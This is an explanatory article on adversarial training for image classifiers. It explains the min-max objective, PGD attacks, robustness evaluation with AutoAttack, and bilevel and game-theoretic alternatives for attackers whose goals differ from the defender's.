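# Min-max adversarial training and its alternatives when attacker and defender are not exact opposites

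## Adversarial training as a game between attacker and defender

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models robust. During training, an attacker alters the model's inputs to make it fail, and the model learns from the altered inputs. In the standard form, the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender (whoever trains the model) minimises, so one side's gain is always the other's loss. This assumption makes training much simpler, but it is often false. A spammer, for example, wants sales and cares about a mail filter's errors only if they lead to sales.

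Researchers developed adversarial training on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda and shifted the numbers that encode it by 0.007, some up and some down. People cannot see a shift of that size, which matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the original "panda" and the altered copy "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, a 2019 review).

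Small changes can be enough because their effects add up across many inputs. If a model computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of $n$ input numbers and the attacker can move each number by at most $\epsilon$, the attacker raises the sum the most by moving every number by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. This raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. The limit on each change stays the same however large the image is, but the total effect grows with $n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $n = 3{,}072$, so at $\epsilon = 8/255$ the sum moves by about $96m$.

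Random noise of the same size as an attack mostly cancels out, so defenders train against an attacker instead. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Training with random noise on every pixel lowered that error only to 86.2%, while training on attacks lowered it to 17.9%.

### The min-max objective

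Before anyone can train against "the attacker", they have to fix what the attacker may do. The attack set $\mathcal S$ lists the allowed changes $\delta$. For small colour images the usual choice is

$$\mathcal S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255\},$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest single entry of $\delta$, ignoring its sign. With pixel values between 0 and 1, each value may move by at most eight of the 255 brightness steps. The set is a rough stand-in for "changes a person would overlook". A sticker on a road sign falls outside it.

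With the set fixed, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem as

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In this formula, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. $L$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which equals $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. Cross-entropy is zero when $p_y = 1$ and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. The attacker solves the inner $\max$ by finding the allowed change to the image that raises the loss the most. The expectation $\mathbb E$ averages this maximum loss over images and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal D$. The defender solves the outer $\min$ by finding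 the parameters that make this average smallest.

In this formula, the attacker chooses after the defender, with full knowledge of $\theta$, and may choose a different $\delta$ for every image. The label $y$ stays fixed whatever $\delta$ does to the picture, which is correct only if a picture of a horse still shows a horse after the attack.

### One training step

For a neural network nobody can solve either half of this problem exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximated the attacker's half with projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in short steps and returns to the attack set whenever it strays outside:

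$$\delta^{t} = \Pi_{\mathcal S}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta^{t-1}, y)\big)\Big).$$

A training step then runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images and give each one a random starting change $\delta^0$ inside $\mathcal S$.
2. Hold the parameters $\theta$ still and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it makes the loss larger.
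3. Move every pixel value by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Apply the projection $\Pi_{\mathcal S}$, which cuts any change beyond the limit back to the limit. If a value already stands 7/255 above the original and the step adds 2/255, the projection returns it to 8/255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, $K$.
6. Hold the finished attack $\delta^K$ still and update the model by ordinary gradient descent on the attacked images, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^K, y)$, with learning rate $\beta$.

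On the next batch, the attacker starts afresh against the updated model. In step 6, the defender treats the attack as a constant, even though the attack depends on $\theta$. The gradient term that accounts for this dependence, called the implicit gradient, can be left out because the attacker and defender have opposed objectives.

Adversarial training takes more computing time than ordinary training because each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Ten-step attacks are common, and they make a training iteration take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

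Mądry and colleagues trained against a seven-step attack with a step size of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as horse and truck. Their wide network reached 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% when the attack ran for twenty steps.

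### How researchers measure robustness

Those results contain the two standard measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. True robust accuracy would count only the images that the model classifies correctly under every change in $\mathcal S$, but nobody can try every change. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a stronger attack might succeed where one failed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and weak attacks can make a model look more robust than it is.

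PGD itself can be weak in this sense. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to the fixed step size, which someone has to guess for each model, and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks until computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A designer can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying all the network's raw outputs by a large constant. PGD then fails against the network, even though the scaling changes none of its decisions and so makes it no more robust.

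Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as safe only if all four fail:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. It starts with a large step, halves it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far.
- Auto-PGD on a loss that does not react to rescaling of the outputs.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the decision.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times.

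Croce and Hein ran their AutoAttack ensemble on more than 50 published models. For all but two, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and an attack tailored to a particular defence can still lower the accuracy further. The public leaderboard RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack as its standard but also accepts results from tailored attacks, and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy found.

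In April 2026, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255. It had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust for the model of Mądry and colleagues, and 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust for an ordinarily trained network. MeanSparse ranked second because a tailored attack reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%, although its 75.28% under AutoAttack was higher than the leader's score.

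Progress on this leaderboard has become very slow. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust models on it, all published between 2018 and 2024. They average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy is on average 7.59 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture.

Robust accuracy of 100% is also the wrong target. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to their training runs and predicted that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. In a small test, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one in ten no longer looked like its label. Keeping $y$ fixed in the formula is a problem here, because the attacker gets full credit for changing an image of a horse until it no longer looks like one.

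### Games, best responses and equilibria

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that one can view adversarial training as "learning to play an adversarial game". We can use terms from game theory to ask what kind of game it is.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. In a non-zero-sum game, the payoffs do not always cancel, so some outcomes can be better or worse for both players. A best response is the strategy that best serves a player's own objective, given the other's strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds after seeing it.

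Outside zero-sum games, who commits first can change the result. Suppose a flood of spam earns the spammer 3 and costs the mail provider 2, while a trickle earns the spammer 1 and costs the provider nothing. The provider can pay 1 for a standing legal team, which makes a flood a loss for the spammer but doesn't reduce the harm to the provider. If both sides choose at the same time, the provider has no reason to hire the team, so the spammer sends a flood and the provider loses 2. The provider loses only 1 if it visibly hires the team first, because the spammer then prefers to send a trickle.

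If the spammer and the provider choose at the same time, the provider never hires the team, because doing so only adds to its losses whatever the spammer does. The spammer expects no team and sends the flood, so the provider loses 2. This is the only Nash equilibrium. If the provider hires the team first and the spammer can see this, the spammer's best response is the trickle, and the provider loses only 1.

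In adversarial training, the defender first commits to $\theta$ and the attacker then responds, as in a leader-follower game. *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023) treats min-max problems as the special case of leader-follower games in which the two players' objectives are exactly opposed.

### The bilevel problem and the complaint against min-max

The general case is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem whose objective depends on the solution of a second one. Write $\phi$ for the attacker's move, $f$ for what the defender wants to make small and $g$ for what the attacker wants to make small. Then the defender solves

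$$\min_\theta f(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi^*(\theta) \in \arg\min_{\phi} g(\theta,\phi),$$

with $\phi$ restricted to the allowed moves. The lower level, on the right, produces the attacker's best response $\phi^*(\theta)$. The upper level chooses $\theta$ with that response in view.

Now set $g = -f$. Making $-f$ as small as possible is the same as making $f$ as large as possible, so the attacker's best response satisfies

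$$f(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)) = \max_\phi f(\theta,\phi),$$

and the whole problem becomes $\min_\theta \max_\phi f(\theta,\phi)$, which is min-max again. In adversarial training $\phi$ is the change $\delta$ to the image, $f$ is the training loss $\ell_{\mathrm{tr}}$ and $g$ is a separate attack loss $\ell_{\mathrm{atk}}$. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, wrote robust training in this form and pointed out that $\ell_{\mathrm{atk}} = -\ell_{\mathrm{tr}}$ gives back the formula of Mądry and colleagues.

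The choice of $g$ can change which model is selected. Suppose the defender is choosing between two models and the attacker has two possible attacks. Against model A, the first attack causes the defender a loss of 5 and the second a loss of 3. Against model B, both cause a loss of 4. The attacker gains more from the second attack against either model. Min-max training scores each model by its worst-case loss, which is 5 for A and 4 for B, so it selects B. The bilevel problem scores each model by its loss under the attack the attacker prefers, which is 3 for A and 4 for B, so it selects A. Model A is the better choice if the defender has judged the attacker's gains correctly, but the worse one if the attacker uses the first attack.

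A separate $g$ also requires a rule for breaking ties, which min-max does not need. When $g = -f$, attacks that suit the attacker equally well also harm the defender equally, so it does not matter which one the attacker chooses. Under any other $g$, the attacker may be indifferent between an attack that hurts the defender badly and one that hardly hurts at all, so the problem is not fully specified without such a rule. A common one, the "optimistic" rule, breaks ties in the defender's favour.

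In their 2023 introduction, Zhang and colleagues object that most defences rest on min-max optimisation, which "requires completely opposing objectives for the defender and attacker" and so limits where it applies. Min-max is indeed the single case $g = -f$ of a much larger family of problems, but the claim that this is a limitation for modelling real attackers needs more support than they give it. Their worked example is a faster training method whose attacker optimises a simplified approximation of $-\ell_{\mathrm{tr}}$, so even there the two objectives are very nearly opposite.

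## What the assumption of exact opposition guarantees and what it costs

A defender who knows little about the attacker has a good reason to assume exact opposition. The resulting limit on the loss holds for every attacker who stays inside the attack set, whatever that attacker wants. The proof takes one line. If $\delta'$ is any allowed change, then by the definition of a maximum

$$L(\theta, x+\delta', y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

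Averaging both sides over the data shows that the attacker causes an expected loss of at most $\rho(\theta)$, the quantity that min-max training minimises. The inequality does not depend on why the attacker chose $\delta'$, so it covers a spammer, a vandal, someone who picks changes at random and someone who has never seen the model.

With cross-entropy, this limit on the loss also limits the error rate. When a model misclassifies an image, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that image is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. An attacker can therefore get at most a fraction $\rho(\theta)/0.69$ of images misclassified. If $\rho(\theta)$ is 0.069, that is at most 10% of images.

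The guarantee requires the true maximum, but PGD finds a large value that may be lower. To test how much lower, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that rare, higher maxima could still exist, so in practice the limit is an estimate.

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, tested an adversarially trained network against attackers with different aims. It classified 45.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under an attack that succeeds if it causes any error. Accuracy was higher against attackers who wanted one particular wrong label for each class, such as "truck" for every dog, ranging from 59.8% to 77.3% depending on the labels.

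They also rewrote the min-max problem in a way that changes what the assumption means. Let $u(y,\hat y)$ be the attacker's payoff when the model labels an image of class $y$ as $\hat y$, let $\delta_u$ be the allowed change that maximises this payoff, and let $\Lambda$ contain every payoff function with values between 0 and 1. If $L$ counts errors, adversarial training is equivalent to

$$\min_\theta \max_{u\in\Lambda}\; \mathbb E\big[L(\theta, x+\delta_u, y)\big].$$

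The worst member of $\Lambda$ is the attacker who gains 1 from any error, so the two problems have the same solution. A defender can therefore use min-max without believing that the attacker wants to cause maximum harm, as long as the defender cannot rule this out.

Theorists sometimes assume exact opposition because it makes terms easier to define. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) models an AI adviser that should help a defender without helping an attacker, and treats the defender and attacker as players in a zero-sum game. The stated reason is that "helpful" and "harmful" then have precise definitions, not that most real interactions are zero-sum.

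### The price of preparing for every attacker

Suppose a mail provider is choosing between two filters, and a spammer has two possible attacks, $x$ and $y$. The provider's losses are:

| | Attack $x$ | Attack $y$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Filter B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Min-max selects B, which limits the provider's loss to 5. If the spammer profits only from $x$, a provider who knows this selects A and loses 2. Choosing B for its guarantee would add 3 to that loss. If the provider is wrong about the spammer, it loses 9 with A, 4 more than with B.

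If the spammer prefers $y$ with probability $q$, filter A has an expected loss of $2(1-q) + 9q = 2 + 7q$, which is below 5 when $q$ is less than 3/7, or about 43%. A provider who cannot survive a loss of 9 should choose B even when $q$ is much lower.

Ehrenberg and colleagues measured the same trade-off on real classifiers. They divided the CIFAR-10 classes into animals and vehicles and assumed an attacker who gains only when an image crosses from one group to the other. Their method, strategic training, replaces $\Lambda$ in the formula above with a smaller set of payoff functions, here those of attackers who want to cross between the groups. The accuracies for a ResNet18 network, in percent, were:

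| Training | No attack | Attacker who wants to cross groups | All-out attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Strategic | 85.1 | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| Adversarial | 79.8 | 67.4 | 45.5 |

Strategic training gains 6.0 percentage points if the belief about the attacker is right and loses 12.1 if the attacker is all-out. By the same calculation as for the filters, its expected accuracy under attack is higher if the chance of an all-out attacker is below about 33%. It is also more accurate on unaltered images, which strengthens the case for it when attackers reach only a small share of the inputs.

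The gain was smaller against attackers who wanted to stay within a group, such as by turning a dog into a cat. Strategic training reached 52.5% against them, compared with 49.6% for adversarial training, and was slightly worse on unaltered images. All-out attacks already produce mostly this kind of error, because similar classes are the easiest to confuse. Knowing the attacker's goal helps most when that goal is very different from what an all-out attacker would do.

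A defender can hedge against a wrong belief about the attacker's goal by training part of the time on attackers with other goals. In tests with single-target attackers, more hedging reduced the damage from a wrong belief. But even a network trained equally on all of these attackers did worse, against the one that hurt it most, than an adversarially trained network did. This hedging improves the average case but does not restore the worst-case guarantee.

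Some of the drawbacks of min-max training can come from a badly chosen loss, which a defender can fix without guessing at the attacker's motives. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) trained small networks to resist only the errors that matter to the defender. They used certified training, which tries to prove for each image that no allowed change can cause a given error. With changes limited to 2/255, a network trained against all errors could not be proven safe from misclassifying frogs as "bird" for 19.90% of frog images. Training against only that error reduced this to 1.20% and lowered the error rate on unaltered images from 31.80% to 27.88%.

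The gains shrank when more errors counted. When all 24 ways of mistaking an animal for a vehicle counted, the unproven share fell from 16.67% to 7.42%. The attacker and defender in this method are still exactly opposed, since the attacker maximises the same narrower loss that the defender minimises. If the defender is indifferent to the other errors, the improvement doesn't depend on any assumption about what the attacker wants. Ehrenberg and colleagues' defender cares about every error, and their method does rely on such an assumption.

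### Which differences in objective matter

Two players' payoffs can fail to cancel and still lead to the min-max solution. In adversarial training the attacker responds to a fixed model, so the only thing that matters is how the attacker ranks the available attacks against that model. Suppose that for every fixed $\theta$ the attacker's payoff $u$ can be written as

$$u(\theta,\delta) = h_\theta\big(L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big),$$

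where $h_\theta$ is a strictly increasing function. Then the attack with the highest loss also has the highest payoff, and the attacker's best responses are those of min-max. The function $h_\theta$ can be different for every model.

In the filter example, suppose the spammer earns 1 from $x$ and 50 from $y$ against filter A, and 7 from either attack against filter B. These payoffs differ widely from the provider's losses of 2, 9, 5 and 5, but the spammer still uses $y$ against A. The provider therefore still loses 9 with A and 5 with B, so B is still the right choice. The spammer who profits only from $x$ fails the test, because against A that spammer prefers $x$, which hurts the provider less than $y$.

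The test is stricter when the defender randomises between models and the attacker must choose before seeing which one is in use. The attacker then compares average payoffs, and applying an increasing function to the payoffs can change which attack has the higher average. Suppose attack $x$ earns 5 against either of two equally likely models, while $y$ earns 0 against one and 9 against the other. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so the attacker uses $x$. Squaring all the payoffs preserves the ranking against each model, but the averages become 25 and 40.5, so the attacker switches to $y$.

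*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) shows that a player's best responses stay the same when the player's payoffs are multiplied by a positive number, and when an amount that depends only on what the other player does is added to them. It also shows that no other rule for transforming payoffs one by one preserves best responses in every game.

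In a strictly competitive game, any change of strategies that makes one player better off makes the other worse off, even when both randomise. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) credits Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou with proving that every such game is a zero-sum game with one player's payoffs rescaled and shifted by a constant. Strictly competitive games are therefore hardly more general than zero-sum games.

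### Why a clean-accuracy term changes nothing

Defenders usually care about unaltered inputs too, and it might seem that this alone makes the game non-zero-sum. Suppose the defender minimises $C(\theta) + R(\theta,\delta)$, where $C$ is the loss on unaltered inputs and $R$ is the loss that depends on the attack. An attacker who maximises only $R$ does not have exactly the opposite objective. But for a fixed model $C(\theta)$ is a constant, so maximising $R$ and maximising $C + R$ lead to the same attack. The whole problem is still min-max:

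$$\min_\theta \Big[C(\theta) + \max_\delta R(\theta,\delta)\Big] = \min_\theta \max_\delta \big[C(\theta) + R(\theta,\delta)\big].$$

TRADES is a widely known training method with this structure. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, defined its objective as

$$\min_\theta \mathbb E\Big[\mathcal L(f_\theta(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} \mathcal L(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x'))\Big],$$

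where $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output on the original image and $x'$ is an allowed altered version of it. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises the model when its output changes under attack. Since $x'$ does not appear in the first term, that term's gradient with respect to $x'$ is zero. The TRADES algorithm computes its attack from the second term alone and then updates the model on both, which is exactly what a min-max attacker on the full objective would require. The factor $1/\lambda$ is positive and does not affect the choice of attack either.

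TRADES changes the attacker's goal because it changes the loss. The attacker of Mądry and colleagues pushes the output away from the correct label, while the TRADES attacker pushes it away from the model's original output. If the model already mistakes a horse for a deer, the TRADES attacker can gain by making it answer "horse". But the defender's second term penalises this same change in output, so attacker and defender are still opposed.

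The defender can choose how much clean accuracy to give up by setting the weight $1/\lambda$. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased a ResNet-18's accuracy under a 20-step attack from 26.53% to 50.64% and lowered its clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. If standard adversarial training reduces accuracy too much for ordinary users, the defender can adjust this weight first, without a new model of the attacker.

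The argument fails if the attacker can affect the usefulness term. For example, an attacker who can make a system refuse legitimate requests may or may not want to. The defender then has to decide whether to count that harm as the attacker's gain.

### Approximation, surrogate or goal

Researchers describe several quite different situations as departures from exact opposition, and each needs its own remedy.

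Some algorithms only approximate the attacker's maximisation of the defender's loss. PGD with a few steps stops early, and Fast-BAT, a fast training method, simplifies the attacker's problem. The intended objectives are still opposite, so the remedy is a better attack or a certificate.

The defender wants few errors but trains with a surrogate loss, cross-entropy, because the error count has no useful gradient. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that an attack can find the exact maximum of such a surrogate without causing any error. The problem is what the loss measures, so more computing time cannot fix it. The BETA method gives the two players different losses and has the attacker target errors directly, so that the attacker more closely opposes the defender's actual goal.

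The attacker's goal may also not be the exact opposite of the defender's. A spammer who pays for every message will skip attacks that cost more than they earn. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that training language models for safety is inherently non-zero-sum. If they gave the attacker the negative of the defender's reward, it could succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is useless to anyone seeking harmful information.

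The defender has a reason to depart from the worst case only if the attacker's goal is not the exact opposite of its own. When training uses a poor approximation or a poor surrogate loss, the defender still wants protection against every allowed attack but doesn't get it. Better results from a method such as BETA are therefore not evidence that real attackers have milder aims, and assuming a milder attacker doesn't fix a weak attack algorithm.

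### When opposition costs nothing

In some games, a defender loses nothing by treating the attacker as an exact opponent, even though the attacker has a different goal. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) proves this for a class of games that models guards and targets. Los Angeles International Airport has used software based on such games to schedule checkpoints, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used such software to assign marshals to flights.

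In a security game, the defender chooses how likely each target is to have a guard, and the attacker attacks one target. Each side's payoff depends on which target is attacked and whether it is guarded, and the two sides' payoffs do not have to sum to zero. The only requirement is that guarding the attacked target helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the defender's Nash equilibrium strategies are exactly those that make the attacker's best possible payoff as small as possible. The defender can therefore find one by solving a zero-sum game in which the attacker's gain counts as the defender's loss. To see why, let $a_i$ be the probability of an attack on target $i$, and let $\Delta_i^d > 0$ be how much a guard there helps the defender. Changing the guard probabilities from $c'_i$ to $c_i$ improves the defender's payoff by

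$$\sum_i a_i\,(c_i - c'_i)\,\Delta_i^d.$$

In the zero-sum version, the harm a guard does to the attacker, $\Delta_i^a > 0$, replaces $\Delta_i^d$. Multiplying each attack probability by $\Delta_i^d/\Delta_i^a$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1 makes the two sums proportional. The same guard schedule is therefore a best response in both games, and only the attacker's equilibrium probabilities differ.

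The result extends to a defender who commits first, under one more condition: any guard who can cover a set of targets must also be able to cover any subset of them. Every optimal strategy for this defender is then also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender does not need to know whether the attacker has watched the guards. Airport checkpoints meet the condition because each covers one place, but air marshals do not because they have to fly complete round trips.

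The spam example with the legal team is not one of these games, because the team does not help the provider once a flood comes. This is why committing first changed the result.

The equivalence also breaks down when the attacker can attack several targets at once. Suppose an attack on one target would be a disaster, and a guard there would barely reduce the damage. A defender who commits first may still guard that target to deter the attacker. If both sides choose at the same time, the guard cannot deter anyone and is more useful elsewhere. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games for each of many settings. When the attacker could attack only one target, the leader's strategy was not a Nash strategy in a small share of games, fewer than 6%, even when guards could not choose to cover only part of a set of targets. With two or three attacked targets, this happened much more often.

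These theorems do not justify standard adversarial training, because they minimise the attacker's payoff and adversarial training minimises the defender's own worst-case loss. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with two targets and one guard:

| | Defender, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Attacker, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Target 2 | −2 | −3 | 0 | 1 |

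A defender who prepares for the worst case guards target 2, which guarantees a payoff of at least −2. But the attacker always prefers target 1, where its payoff is at least 2, compared with at most 1 at target 2, so the defender gets −1. A defender who instead minimises the attacker's payoff guards target 1 and gets 0. To do this, the defender must know the attacker's payoffs, which isn't necessary for the worst-case guarantee.

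## Why opposed objectives make training simple

A defender who models the attacker as having separate payoffs must find out what those payoffs are and also faces a harder training step. In standard adversarial training, the defender can compute an attack and then hold it fixed while updating the model, because the attacker maximises the defender's loss. Against most other attackers, holding the attack fixed gives the wrong update.

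### The defender's full gradient

Changing the model affects the defender's loss in two ways. The new parameters change the loss under the current attack, and they also lead the attacker to choose a different attack. In the bilevel notation, $f$ is the defender's loss and $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the attacker's best response to the parameters $\theta$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{d}{d\theta} f(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)) = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta f(\theta,\phi^*)}_{\text{direct term}} + \Big(\underbrace{\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{implicit gradient}}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi f(\theta,\phi^*).$$

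The direct term is the gradient with the attack held fixed. The second term is the product of the implicit gradient and $\nabla_\phi f$. The implicit gradient is the rate at which the attacker's best response changes with the parameters, and $\nabla_\phi f$ is the sensitivity of the defender's loss to the attack. For a network with 11 million parameters and images of 3,072 numbers each, every training image has its own implicit gradient, a matrix with about 34 billion entries.

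If the attacker maximises $f$ itself, training does not require this matrix. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2023 introduction to bilevel optimization, show why for an attacker who can choose any $\phi$. At a maximum, $\nabla_\phi f = 0$, so the second term vanishes whatever the implicit gradient is.

Real attackers have to stay inside an attack set, so this argument needs an extra step. When each pixel value can change by at most 8/255, some changes stop short of the limit, and the slope of the loss there is zero as before. Other changes reach the limit because the loss would keep rising beyond it. Their slope is not zero, but a very small change in the model leaves these pixel changes at the limit, so their implicit gradient is zero. The product of the slope and the implicit gradient is therefore zero in both cases.

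### Danskin's theorem

The general result is a theorem that the mathematician John Danskin published in the 1960s. Write $r(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ for the worst-case loss on one image, and $\mathcal S^*(\theta)$ for the set of attacks that reach this maximum. The theorem assumes that $\mathcal S$ is closed, bounded and the same for every $\theta$, and that $L$ is continuous and has a continuous gradient in $\theta$. The rate at which $r$ changes as the parameters move in a direction $v$ of length 1 is then

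$$D_v\, r(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal S^*(\theta)} v^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

If only one attack $\delta^*$ reaches the maximum, this simplifies to

$$\nabla r(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

When the attacker's and defender's objectives are opposites, the defender can compute the exact gradient of the worst-case loss by finding the best attack and differentiating the loss with that attack held fixed.

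If $\delta^*$ stays fixed while the parameters vary, the worst-case loss $r$ is never below the loss under $\delta^*$, and the two are equal at the current $\theta$. The gap between them is therefore at its minimum of zero at $\theta$. If $r$ has a gradient there, the gap's gradient is zero, so the two losses have the same gradient. This holds whether $\delta^*$ lies inside the attack set or on its boundary.

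The theorem requires the attack set to be the same for every model. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the objectives are exactly opposed but the attacker's options depend on the defender's choice. The defender chooses $\theta$ between −1 and 1 to minimise $\theta^2 - \theta\phi - \phi^2$, the attacker chooses $\phi$ to maximise it, and a constraint forces $\phi = \theta$. The defender's loss is then $-\theta^2$, with slope $-2\theta$. The direct term is $2\theta - \phi = \theta$, which has the opposite sign. A defender who follows it ends at $\theta = 0$, the worst possible choice. The same problem could arise when an attacker can use only changes that the model's own detector lets through.

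### One response, two games

Two small games show how opposed objectives simplify training. In both, the model has one parameter $t$, the attack is one number $d$, and the attacker's best response is $d = t$.

In the opposed game, the defender minimises and the attacker maximises

$$f(t,d) = (t-1)^2 + td - \tfrac12 d^2.$$

The slope of the loss in $d$ is $t - d$, so the attacker's best response is $d = t$. Substituting this response gives the defender a loss of $(t-1)^2 + t^2/2$, whose slope in $t$ is $3t - 2$. A defender who treats the attack as fixed gets a slope of $2(t-1) + d$, which also becomes $3t - 2$ after substituting $d = t$. Both calculations give the optimum $t = 2/3$, where the loss is 1/3.

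In the second game, the defender minimises $(t-1)^2 + d$ and the attacker maximises $td - d^2/2$. The attacker's best response is again $d = t$, so the defender's loss becomes $(t-1)^2 + t$. Its slope is $2(t-1) + 1$, and the optimum is $t = 0.5$ with a loss of 0.75. A defender who treats the attack as fixed computes the slope as $2(t-1)$, chooses $t = 1$ and gets a loss of 1. The missing 1 in the slope is the implicit gradient times the loss's sensitivity to the attack, both of which are 1.

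The shortcut can also move the defender in the wrong direction. At $t = 0.75$ the direct term is −0.5, so the defender raises $t$, but the full gradient is +0.5, so raising $t$ increases the loss. The two have opposite signs for all $t$ between 0.5 and 1.

The pair $t = 1$, $d = 1$ is the Nash equilibrium of the second game. A defender that ignores the attacker's response solves the game in which both sides choose at the same time, and so loses the benefit of committing first. The mail provider in the earlier spam example made the same mistake when it saw no reason to hire the legal team. In the opposed game, the Nash equilibrium $t = d = 2/3$ is also the best commitment, so the defender loses nothing by ignoring the attacker's response.

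Even with opposed objectives, the defender can treat the attack as fixed only for a small step. Suppose the coupling in the opposed game is twice as strong, so that the loss is $(t-1)^2 + 2td - d^2/2$ and the attacker's best response is $d = 2t$. The optimum is $t = 1/3$, and small gradient steps reach it. Suppose the defender instead jumps each time to the best $t$ against the last attack, which is $t = 1 - d$. Starting from $t = 0$, the values are then 1, −1, 3, −5 and so on, moving further from the optimum each time.

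Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that alternating best responses can fail to converge in a zero-sum game, even with a linear classifier. This can happen even though the game has a unique Nash equilibrium in which neither side randomises, and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust.

### Boundaries, ties and unfinished attacks

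When the attacker has its own objective, the defender's loss can have a kink where the attacker's response reaches the edge of the attack set. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, the defender minimises $\theta + \phi^*(\theta)$, where $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the attacker's response. The attacker picks the $\phi$ between 1/2 and 1 that is closest to $\theta$, so its response stays at 1/2 until $\theta$ passes 1/2 and then follows $\theta$. The slope of the defender's loss therefore jumps from 1 to 2 at $\theta = 1/2$, where the gradient does not exist. If the defender's loss were $-(\theta-\phi)^2$, the exact opposite of this attacker's, the slope at that point would be zero from both sides.

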